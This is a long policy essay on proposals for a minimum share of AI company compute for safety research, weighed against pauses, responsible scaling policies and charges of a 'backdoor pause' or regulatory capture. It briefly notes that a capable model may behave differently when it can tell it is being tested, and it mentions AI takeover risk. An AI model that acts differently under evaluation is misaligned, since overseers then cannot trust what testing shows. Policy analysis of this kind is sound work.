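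Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. None of these sets a share of spending for safety research. But his argument for coordination shares a premise with the investment case, since he says coordination would let companies gain time without giving up their commercial advantage. At a conference a few days later, he added that businesses are using perhaps 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value, which suggests that customers could still gain a lot from existing models during a slowdown.

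In the November follow-up, Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He still wants companies to slow down enough to get through what he regards as the most dangerous period. Anthropic delayed training its next model, and Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post, that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence against the idea that a company always suffers for holding back alone.

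By his own account, Amodei spent years supporting investment in safety while seeing little point in slowing AI, before he changed his mind about slowing. This counts against the claim that the two are the same thing. He described his 2023 views in retrospect, but other people also separate the two ideas. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes safety progress, which makes it possible to develop stronger AI safely, from capability restraint, which means holding development back when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. Leicht points out that a person can want either strict safety standards or slower progress without wanting the other.

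Amodei started by asking for safety spending and ended up asking for a slowdown. A suspicious reader could conclude that other people who ask for safety spending may do the same. But Amodei announced the change and gave his reasons, so his case isn't an example of concealment.

### Zuckerberg's share of compute

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had already supported Amodei's proposal when Zuckerberg (2026) replied to the calls for a slowdown on 15 September, in a post that didn't name Amodei. He argued that companies don't need a common rule because they already have good reasons to make their models safe. He said people won't use agents that don't do what they ask, and companies face serious legal liability for harm. He also argued that alignment, roughly getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, was becoming one of the most important ways for companies to compete, and that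 any lab that neglected it would fall behind. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same.

This is the investment case without the floor. It works reasonably well for accidents that customers notice, and the Muse delay is a fair example. It works less well for harm to everyone else, because a customer may be very pleased with an agent that puts other people at risk. Zuckerberg's August essay defines alignment as helping each person pursue their own goals, within legal and safety limits. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep companies liable for the harm they cause, but neither thinks liability is enough without regulation.

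The August essay also gives a reason to doubt that competition will keep AI safe. Zuckerberg writes there that once AI systems can improve themselves, any lab that doesn't give them substantial compute to do so will fall behind. Competition would therefore push every lab towards self-improving AI, even though he fears that one such system could become more powerful than everyone else combined.

In the September post, quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Zuckerberg recommended putting "the significant majority of compute towards serving people" instead of into a race to build AI that improves itself. He said Meta had made this commitment and other labs could too. The August version would still leave enough compute for self-improvement "to remain competitive". Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, describes it as a plan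 to outbuild the race, not to stop it.

Zuckerberg's minimum share is for customers and includes nothing for safety research, but it could slow a company down more than a safety floor would. He gives no number, so suppose a "significant majority" means 60%. The imaginary company that Dean and Larsen describe uses 19% of its compute for customers and 64% for capabilities research. If it reached 60% for customers by taking compute from capabilities research, the research share would fall to 23%. That would delay the company by about 11 months if its compute triples every year. It could avoid the delay by roughly doubling its compute and giving all the new chips to customers, which is close to what Zuckerberg has in mind. The commitment might also have hardly any effect, because he contrasts serving people with self-improvement, not with capabilities research in general, and a company could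 say that it trains stronger models in order to serve people.

Zuckerberg accepts that the way a lab divides its compute affects safety, but he opposes a coordinated slowdown. He objects to policies that hold American labs back, and in August he warned that delaying their releases by even a month could put American leadership at risk. He might therefore object less to a floor that companies met by adding chips than to one they met by cutting capabilities research, though he has not endorsed either. Both his proposal and Amodei's suit their own companies. Leicht mentions the cynical view that Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow.

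### Does spending more make AI safer?

A floor measures what a company spends, not how safe its models are. A company could comply by spending 25% of its compute on badly chosen experiments, while a rival that spent 10% on better ones would break the rule. Leicht says that limits on resources such as compute are popular because they are "easy to measure and easy to agree to", but that companies could game them fairly easily. They could game a minimum too, for example by running a large experiment just to use up the safety allowance by December.

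Supporters can reply that results are even harder to measure. A clean record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. A company with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would avoid one in nine years out of ten, and a regulator who waited for the catastrophe would act too late. Testing models before release provides earlier evidence, but a capable model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. An auditor can at least count compute before anything goes wrong.

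Other rules try to regulate results more directly. Leicht describes "safety gates", standards that a company must meet before it can develop AI further, and recommends combining them with limits on resources and speed. Compulsory insurance would charge companies for risk instead of rewarding spending, since a careful company could pay a lower premium. But writing the standards and setting the premiums would both require judging how dangerous a model is, which a floor avoids.

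This reply justifies measuring spending when nothing better is available, but it doesn't help anyone choose the percentage. If nobody can measure how much safer a model becomes, nobody can show that 25% is a better investment than 5%. The number has to come from another source, as when ptd took one from the construction costs of nuclear power plants.

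## Do advocates of a pause see floors as a substitute for one?

The pause advocates who have written about safety research floors don't think a floor could replace a pause. Some, including ptd and the AI Futures Project, support a floor as a step towards a slowdown. Others think half-measures do too little and make risky development look responsible, an effect critics call safety-washing. The AI researcher Stuart Russell supports a safety requirement that could stop some AI development for years, but he doesn't call it a moratorium.

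People who worry about AI have also argued among themselves about whether it is honest to ask in public for less than they want. Their dispute is relevant to the charge of a backdoor pause because some of the most direct testimony that supporters of safety measures hid their views comes from their allies.

### A step towards a slowdown

ptd concedes that a 25% safety floor looks like "a bad joke" beside plans that would hold capabilities research below 20% of compute. ptd still wants middle-ground commitments with concrete demands and clear triggers, as precedents that "prepare for a more sophisticated pause".

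The AI Futures Project's August proposals suggest what those precedents could be. The group recommended a pilot in which companies would devote at least 5–20% of their compute to safety. It expected the pilot to do more immediate good than its other ideas, and it wanted companies and regulators to practise, since nobody had worked out how much of the research to publish. Pacing early would also build know-how and make later pacing easier. Companies would learn from a pilot too. A company that had to jump from 2% of its compute on safety to 50% when a pause began would waste much of that compute, because it wouldn't have enough good projects ready or enough people to run them.

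The group acknowledges in a footnote that a safety minimum could pace the frontier by itself if the government set it high enough. Its views on timing have hardened. In August some members thought immediate aggressive pacing would clearly be good, while others rated it neutral or weakly good. On 10 November Lifland wrote for the group that companies should begin pacing as soon as possible. On 1 December Lifland called for a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the US was serious. Under this plan, the US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

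An opponent could read those four months as a slippery slope from a 5% pilot to a pause. That is a fair reading of the group's intentions, since it wants AI to slow down a great deal and likes floors partly for that reason. But it published each of these positions under its own name, so there was no hidden plan.

The group wants more than a floor mainly because it thinks the world needs much more time. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The AI Futures Project estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the US stopped entirely, so American rules alone can't provide those years. A 25% floor that came entirely out of capabilities research would provide about four months.

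Dean and Larsen expect their much tighter cap to gain a year, which they think is probably still too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up something more durable. One candidate is the AI Futures Project's Plan A, an international deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Another is Plan S, a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

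A floor could still have an advantage over a pause that only delays training runs. Lifland points out that during such a pause, better methods pile up unused and could cause a burst of progress when training resumes, or China could steal them. A floor that takes compute from capabilities research limits experiments as well as training, so fewer improvements would pile up.

A floor could also operate during a pause. The AI Futures Project's simplest pause sends all compute to customers, but the group would like to set some aside for safety if regulators could police it. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a pause at a single company. The company would move its capabilities researchers to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and would resume training if nobody else followed. It might spend more on safety than any floor would require, depending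 on how many people moved to alignment.

### Does one step lead to another?

The case for starting with a floor depends on a small success making a bigger one more likely. The responsible scaling policy (RSP) is the closest thing to a test of that idea. A company with an RSP promises to test its models for dangerous abilities, and to stop building stronger ones if its safeguards aren't good enough for what the tests find.

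Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that RSPs were a better route to a pause than campaigning for one. He works at Anthropic and helped draft its policy. He complained that pause campaigners hadn't said what would have to happen before development could resume, whereas an RSP includes that condition. He also expected companies to accept strict rules for future models more readily than for current ones, because they would give up only potential profits. ptd's floor has the same advantage, because it wouldn't apply until models were much stronger than today's.

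Hubinger thought that early commitments would also build influence. He cited research suggesting that American presidents tend to gain influence rather than lose it when they get bills through Congress. This is weak evidence for a strategy aimed at AI companies. A president's popularity may also explain both why he won the votes and why he kept his influence afterwards.

Events since 2023 have mostly not gone as Hubinger hoped. In his plan, governments would see companies following RSPs and then make the policies compulsory. At the start of 2025, a reader reviewing his post saw no likely way to get reasonable policies at 80% of companies in time. The reader noted that even Anthropic had not added requirements for its next danger level about a year and a half after publishing its policy.

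Another reader returned to the post after hearing Holden Karnofsky, a well-known supporter of RSPs, say in an interview that a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did "was never the intent". The reader also noticed that Anthropic had softened its policy. In the first version, the company wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. In the second, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold.

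A voluntary 25% commitment could shrink in the same way before it took effect, much as OpenAI later redescribed its 20% pledge. In Hubinger's defence, his full plan has not been tried, because governments mostly never took the second step. Anyone who wants to build on a floor therefore has a reason to put it into law early. Accelerationists can take some comfort that RSPs have not led to a general pause.

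### Too little, or worse than nothing

The campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI want far more than a spending rule. PauseAI seeks a halt to training more powerful models, and ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. MIRI's Plan S could postpone superintelligence for decades. A company that gave 25% of its compute to safety could still use the rest to build what these groups want to prevent. Their position is easy to understand if the safety problem will take decades to solve, because a company that spent heavily on safety for two years and then built superintelligence would still be gambling, with only slightly better information.

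A weak measure could also do harm by reassuring people. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos (2023) argued that RSPs did this by giving a rosy and misleading picture of the risks. He wrote that if a company can't rule out a 1% chance of extinction, "catastrophic scaling" might be a more accurate name than "responsible scaling". He suggested calling the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and stating clearly at the start of each one what it was and wasn't.

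A floor could mislead people at least as easily. A company might advertise that a quarter of its compute goes to safety, and a busy legislator might conclude that the company had the problem under control.

Supporters and critics of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) disagreed about whether weak measures hinder strong ones. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023), who had helped develop RSPs, thought that even the early ones made a pause more likely because they created urgency about protective measures. He also wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

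Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, co-founders of the AI company Conjecture, described the opposite experience in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They had been urging politicians and others to stop progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. People kept telling them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them and that there was an acceptable way to continue towards AGI. They blamed responsible scaling policies (RSPs) for this response and accused Dario Amodei of using Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look extreme.

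A reader of Hubinger's post transcribed a podcast from 6 October 2023 in which Amodei explained the policy. He put building as fast as possible at one extreme and a pause at the other. He said he had some sympathy for the people who wanted a pause, but their position didn't make much sense to him. He was clearly presenting a moderate measure as the sensible alternative to a pause. This doesn't show that the measure hurt pause advocates, since Amodei might have opposed a pause just as firmly without it.

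Katja Grace, who has argued for slowing AI since 2022, thinks people worry too much about getting regulation exactly right. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, writes that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than making sure not to stop AI too much. Badly designed rules, she says, would very often just slow AI by accident, and she considers that harm tiny compared with the harm of regulating too little. On her view, a clumsy floor that slowed AI more than intended would be a minor mistake, whereas an accelerationist would see the extra slowdown as the policy's main harm.

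### When is a safety requirement a moratorium?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed. Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, said the group wasn't asking for "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* (2025). He described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

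There is a good case for his description. Governments require companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and nobody calls this a moratorium on medicine. The 2023 letter asked for a halt of at least six months regardless of what developers did in the meantime. Under the 2025 statement, developers and scientists could end the ban by meeting its conditions, and companies could keep building AI that fell short of superintelligence.

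But drug companies know how to run a trial, whereas nobody yet knows how to show that superintelligence would be safe. If finding out took twenty years, Russell's requirement would differ little from a twenty-year moratorium for a company that wanted to build superintelligence. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) counts any demand for safety before a particular development as slowing AI, because it "implies slower progress". By that definition, Russell wants to slow AI, whether or not his requirement is called a pause.

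His remark could mislead someone who heard nothing else about the statement. But it is poor evidence of concealment, because the signatories called for a prohibition in a short public text.

A floor is much less restrictive than what Russell supports, because a company could comply with one for ten years without being able to show that superintelligence was safe.

### Is it dishonest to ask for less than you want?

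Grace began her 2022 essay by complaining that people who feared AI might kill everyone had hardly considered trying to slow it down. Some had considered versions of the idea, she wrote, but generally under other names. One was to shift effort from research that led more directly to danger to other work, which a floor does if it takes compute from capabilities research. She suspected that people were "wincing" at the plain aim of slowing AI, but said this might be unfair.

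Most of the people Grace describes in that passage had rejected or avoided the idea of slowing AI. Some thought a slowdown would mostly hold back the more careful companies. Others valued their friendships with the people building AI and felt that campaigning against their work would be a betrayal. Grace doesn't accuse them of pursuing a slowdown in secret, so an opponent, who might quote the passage as an admission, would be overstating it.

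Leahy and Alfour made the accusation directly in October 2023, in the same week that Bengio and colleagues called for a third of research budgets. They said that too many people had described the following approach to them:

1. It would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but this isn't feasible.
2. They should therefore advocate something feasible, even if it isn't ideal.
3. If they voiced an extreme view, people would take their feasible proposals less seriously.
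4. So they should be tactical about what they say, without telling outright lies.

Leahy and Alfour still called this lying, because people who hide their beliefs in this way can predict that others will be misled. They also thought it was bad strategy, because each person who kept quiet made a halt look like a fringe idea and made it harder for others to call for one.

Their account supports the suspicion behind the backdoor charge, and they had no interest in helping opponents of regulation. But they were mostly describing private conversations with people they didn't name, so outsiders can't check their claims. The conversations were about pauses and moratoriums, and the main example of a tactical compromise was the RSP, not a floor. One reader asked whether most people at the labs and at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, actually believed that progress should stop.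 If they didn't, they had nothing to confess, and the accusation would mistake ordinary disagreement for secret dishonesty. Accelerationists risk the same mistake when they infer that someone who supports a floor secretly wants a pause.

In the most popular reply to Leahy and Alfour, a reader defended compromise. The reader argued that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more achievable, and that this is not at all dishonest unless the campaigner misrepresents the preference for $20 elsewhere. Another reader, who worked in animal advocacy, doubted that other social movements would have made any progress if they had refused to compromise.

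The wage example is a good answer to the claim that compromise is always deceitful, but it fits a floor imperfectly. It is much less obvious that someone who wants more money for safety research might also want to stop companies from training stronger models than that someone who supports $15 might also like $20. Suppose a legislator would vote for a floor to fund research but not as preparation for a pause. A campaigner who wants a pause and doesn't tell her has misled her about something that would change her vote, even if everything the campaigner said was true. The campaigner could fix this by mentioning the pause while still asking only for a floor.

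Soon after Leahy and Alfour's post, Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're not ready*, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now". He supported RSPs anyway, describing them as a good compromise with people whose views differed from his.

Campos thanked Karnofsky for saying so publicly and asked him to put something similar at the top of a post about RSPs by ARC, the research organisation that had promoted them. The request was reasonable, because an official who read only ARC's post would have missed Karnofsky's stated preference.

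Supporters of a pause weren't the only people accused of holding back what they believed. A reader replying to Leahy and Alfour accused Sam Altman of a lie of omission in his testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. A senator had quoted Altman's earlier view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. When another witness remarked that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. If the reader is right, Altman was making AI sound less dangerous than he believed it to be, which someone trying to win support for a pause would be unlikely to do.

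Hubinger openly described how a safety rule could become a stop. He didn't think a permanent halt was realistic yet, but he wrote that the best way to get one would still be through RSPs, with thresholds "essentially impossible to meet". That closely matches what critics mean by a backdoor pause, and a floor could work in the same way if someone kept raising the percentage. Hubinger also inspired the AI Futures Project's idea of a safety minimum with published results, as the group acknowledges in a footnote. This shows that people who propose such rules understand the possibility, though not that Hubinger or the group wants to use a floor this way.

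More people have argued for candour since then. In 2025 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, urged people to have the courage to say what they really believed about the dangers of AI, including to policymakers, without embarrassment. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Axios in 2026 that it was worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

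People can follow this advice and still compromise. elifland and romeo compare a cap on capabilities research with a rule that companies must use older models for that research. They would prefer to have both, but would push for just one if it turned out to be much more feasible. Westover and Sheffield also state their aim openly, since their first requirement for a definition of capabilities work is that limiting such work should substantially slow AI progress.

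### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter behind much of the current debate. An early copy listed 1,171 signatories and a later one 1,386. They wrote that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that society "may need the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI progress.

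The letter's signatories did not ask for a safety research floor or any other minimum for safety spending. They also did not ask any company to slow down at the time, as Nolan (2026) notes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) also points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

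The letter's signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team that complained of too little compute. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, also signed, about seven weeks before Zuckerberg argued against a coordinated slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

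People had different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate even before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, supported the idea but warned in a comment on the later copy that bad implementation could make things worse. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". He said the companies want to be able to slow down at some point, with a third party to support them.

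In 2023 Leahy and Alfour warned that people who spoke honestly would suffer for it personally in the short term. By 2026 the chief scientists of competing companies were willing to sign a request for tools to slow AI down, so supporters of pacing had much less reason to hide that aim. But a campaigner facing a hostile legislature might still prefer to talk only about research funding.

Open advocacy of a slowdown doesn't answer the charge of intention, and for people like Gao it confirms the charge. Opponents once had to guess that he wanted a slowdown, but now they can quote him. The letter is weaker evidence about the other signatories, because wanting the ability to slow AI development is different from wanting to slow it now. It is weaker still as evidence of their views on floors, which many of them may never have considered.

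The signatories also left open what pacing would involve. Leicht expects that until someone defines it, opponents will accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and he thinks some supporters will promise benefits that never arrive. A signatory who supports a floor could avoid some of this by stating the percentage, where the compute should come from, and whether a delay would be an unwanted side effect or part of the purpose.

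## What do opponents suspect lies behind safety proposals?

Some opponents of AI safety rules suspect a backdoor pause, in which people who want AI stopped use safety to slow it down. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which the leading AI companies shape the rules to hold back their competitors. Critics often make both accusations together, although the motives are nearly opposite. A campaigner who wants to stop AI hopes a rule will slow Anthropic and OpenAI, while a company seeking an advantage hopes it will slow everyone else.

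Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made both accusations in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an economist's account of how America came to ban alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely thought drink was harmful, and bootleggers supported it because they profited from selling drink illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who believe AI may destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are heads of AI companies who would make more money if regulation kept out startups and free, open models. The two groups can support the same law without conspiring.

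### Safety as a cover for slowing AI

Andreessen took the suspicion of a backdoor pause much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, eight days before Bengio and colleagues asked for a third of research budgets to go to safety. He listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he considered a decades-long campaign against technology, and he wrote that slowing AI would cost lives. He opposed regulation and slowing in general, not spending on safety research. His firm invests in AI startups, which regulation could burden.

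The accusation that safety proposals are disguised hostility to technology is hard to test, because it doesn't depend on what a proposal contains. It would apply to both a mild 5% floor and a ten-year ban.

Leading the Future turned the same outlook into a political campaign. It is a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, and in 2025 its leaders described a vast force trying to slow the deployment of AI. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the PAC started with more than $100 million from Andreessen's firm, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes AI regulation in general, and has backed overriding state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard to replace them. Its donors have an interest in the outcome because they own or run companies that regulation would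 bind.

Some of those donors have backed away. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and an aide to Conway said he regretted giving. The group has also spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, which suggests that its strategists don't regard every safety bill as a pause in disguise.

In September 2026, officials in the Trump administration aimed the accusation at effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them work on AI safety, often inside the leading companies. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, one of its under-secretaries, called the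 movement's ideology dangerous. The administration opposes AI regulation in general. It fears losing ground to China and worries that a slowdown could cause a fall in the stock market, which AI shares have lifted.

Some of the hostility has little to do with how fast AI is developed. The department had fallen out with Anthropic the previous winter over who decides how the military can use the company's models. When the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained of rhetoric used to "strong arm the United States military", his grievance was different from Andreessen's.

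Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has followed these groups since 2023. In *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (2026), she argues that their politics are authoritarian and that they have turned philosophical thought experiments into proposals for mass surveillance of researchers. Her criticism of control over research is somewhat relevant to a floor that auditors have to check, but counting chips is much less intrusive than watching individual researchers.

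### Safety as a cover for market power

David Sacks made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture on the weekend that Amodei published his September essay. Sacks, a technology investor, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for anything in return. He objected to suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to a government approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause.

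Sacks also thinks the companies have selfish reasons to slow down. *Hey Dario* (2026), a Washington Free Beacon editorial that takes his side, quotes his argument that a truly damaging cyberattack could expose OpenAI or Anthropic to massive claims, and that customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He considers it "simply good business" for the companies to give up some raw power for reliability. Zuckerberg used much the same reasoning to argue that companies don't need a common rule.

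Sacks doesn't object to the slowdown itself, so he isn't accusing anyone of a backdoor pause. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it". But antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back production, and he opposed the waiver that might make such an agreement lawful. Each company could still slow down alone, though it would risk losing customers to the other.

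Most of his objections don't apply to a safety research floor. A company can adopt one, or a legislature can impose one, without any deal between competitors. A floor doesn't require a government to approve each model, and it doesn't change product liability. His doubts about auditors would still apply. He questioned the independence of METR, the evaluation group Amodei had suggested as an outside monitor, because he considers it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

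Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, explains how safety rules could protect large companies in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). An audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily and a startup can't. Liability grows with what a product does, so he thinks it would cost Anthropic more. He also quotes Amodei's remark that antitrust law makes it helpful for the US government to mediate between the companies. Erickson is criticizing outside audits and a federal approval process.

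Dave Karpf shares the suspicion but wants more government control of AI. He believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that every one of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would require rivals to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf has no evident stake in an AI company, and he objects to a regulatory system designed by the industry, not to a floor or slower development.

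Karpf is particularly doubtful about evaluators with desks inside the companies. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but supervisors work in banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited.

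Hanley and Rao (2026), who are also outside the accelerationist camp, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they offer their own way to structure talks between the companies. Evidence of regulatory capture therefore doesn't settle whether there should be less regulation. Sacks would rely on lawsuits and the market, while Karpf wants regulators whom the companies can't dismiss.

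Whether a floor would favour the leading companies depends largely on the percentage. A company that already meets the minimum need not change anything, while a rival below it has to move compute to safety research or buy chips. If Anthropic campaigned for a floor of 6% of research compute, roughly the share it estimates it already gives to safety, Karpf's suspicion would look well founded. A 25% floor would cost Anthropic a lot too. The auditing costs could still favour large companies, but a floor that applied only to frontier developers would spare most startups.

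### Shared donors

Opponents often point to who pays for AI safety work. Wang (2026) alleges a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the student-run Stanford Review. Much of the case concerns the employees' letter of July 2026, which received organisational support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Wang traces both to effective altruism.

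Some of the links are well established. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. He also advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the philanthropic organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

Other links are much weaker. Wang notes that Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the disgraced crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. But Hedley was at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after the fund collapsed in 2022. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, used to work at the Roots of Progress Institute. Wang counts this as a tie to effective altruism, but the institute promotes technological progress, so it would be an unlikely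 place to train people who wanted to stop it.

Wang has shown that some of the people behind the letter share donors, employers and a social circle. These ties don't show that they hid their aim, since they openly asked in the letter for tools to pace AI. The ties also don't explain why more than a thousand employees of competing companies signed, most of whom had good salaries and didn't need grants.

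Erickson cites similar ties as evidence of regulatory capture. His column is about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and warned that the industry was "gambling with our lives". According to Erickson, the first three accounts to spread Coxon's post belonged to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. Coxon also received a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022. Erickson concludes that the people who own Anthropic also fund the movement demanding its regulation.

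This is a conflict of interest, and officials should know about it when they take advice from these groups. But it's compatible with several motives. Tallinn might expect regulation to protect his investment, or he might believe AI is dangerous and accept a loss on it.

Erickson adds that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, and parts of it needed more checking. The column says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Tallinn led it and Moskovitz was one of the other investors. It also dates Sacks's reply to a Friday, but Amodei's essay came out on a Saturday and Sacks had replied by the Sunday. The column reports that 76% of a sample of accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign. Most social media users live outside the United States, so a high share of foreign accounts is weak evidence of an organised campaign.

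Wang thinks effective altruists' ties to the AI industry help them slow it down. Williams (2026), a critic from the other side, argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies to stop the industry, and too willing to hand the future to AI. The ties alone don't show which of them is right.

The safety movement has money and a strategy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. This created a supply of people who found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Weiss-Blatt had earlier criticised the spending in Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, describing a campaign backed by technology billionaires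 that had taken over the industry, its media coverage and its regulation. She cited a calculation that the half a billion dollars spent on AI existential safety could have saved 100,000 lives if donors had spent it on malaria. This is a serious objection to the donors' priorities, but it doesn't suggest that they were dishonest about their aims.

Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies, defends the accused in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026). He concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism, but he thinks the accusation applies equally to the people making it. He used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts, sorted them into nine lines of attack, and found that each line spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of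 the posts came from accounts with ties to the White House, Andreessen's firm, Leading the Future and other political groups.

Johnston's evidence has the same weakness as Wang's. He searched for accounts that were spreading these attacks, so he was bound to find people with reasons to spread them. A resignation post with 173 million views would also provoke a burst of replies without any coordination. He does report that some of the busiest critics had no known links to the industry, including a few on the left who dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

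### Message testing

In message testing, a campaign tries several versions of an argument on the public and keeps the most persuasive. Weiss-Blatt treats this as evidence of an organised effort to spread panic. A summary of one of her articles, in the newsletter Ben's Bites, describes surveys by two groups, Campaign for AI Safety and Existential Risk Observatory, on how best to convince people that AI could cause human extinction. The phrase "dangerous AI" worked better with Republicans, and "superintelligent AI" with Democrats.

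The groups did run such tests, and one of them was open about both the testing and its wish for a pause. *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*, a forum post, reproduces a newsletter in which the campaign's founder, Nik Samoylov, wrote that he was testing messages for a handbook on communicating existential risk and calling for a moratorium. He invited readers to contribute arguments. He was also trying out a radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia, and the campaign had $2,073.24 in its account. Its supporters could join an online workspace called AGI Moratorium HQ.

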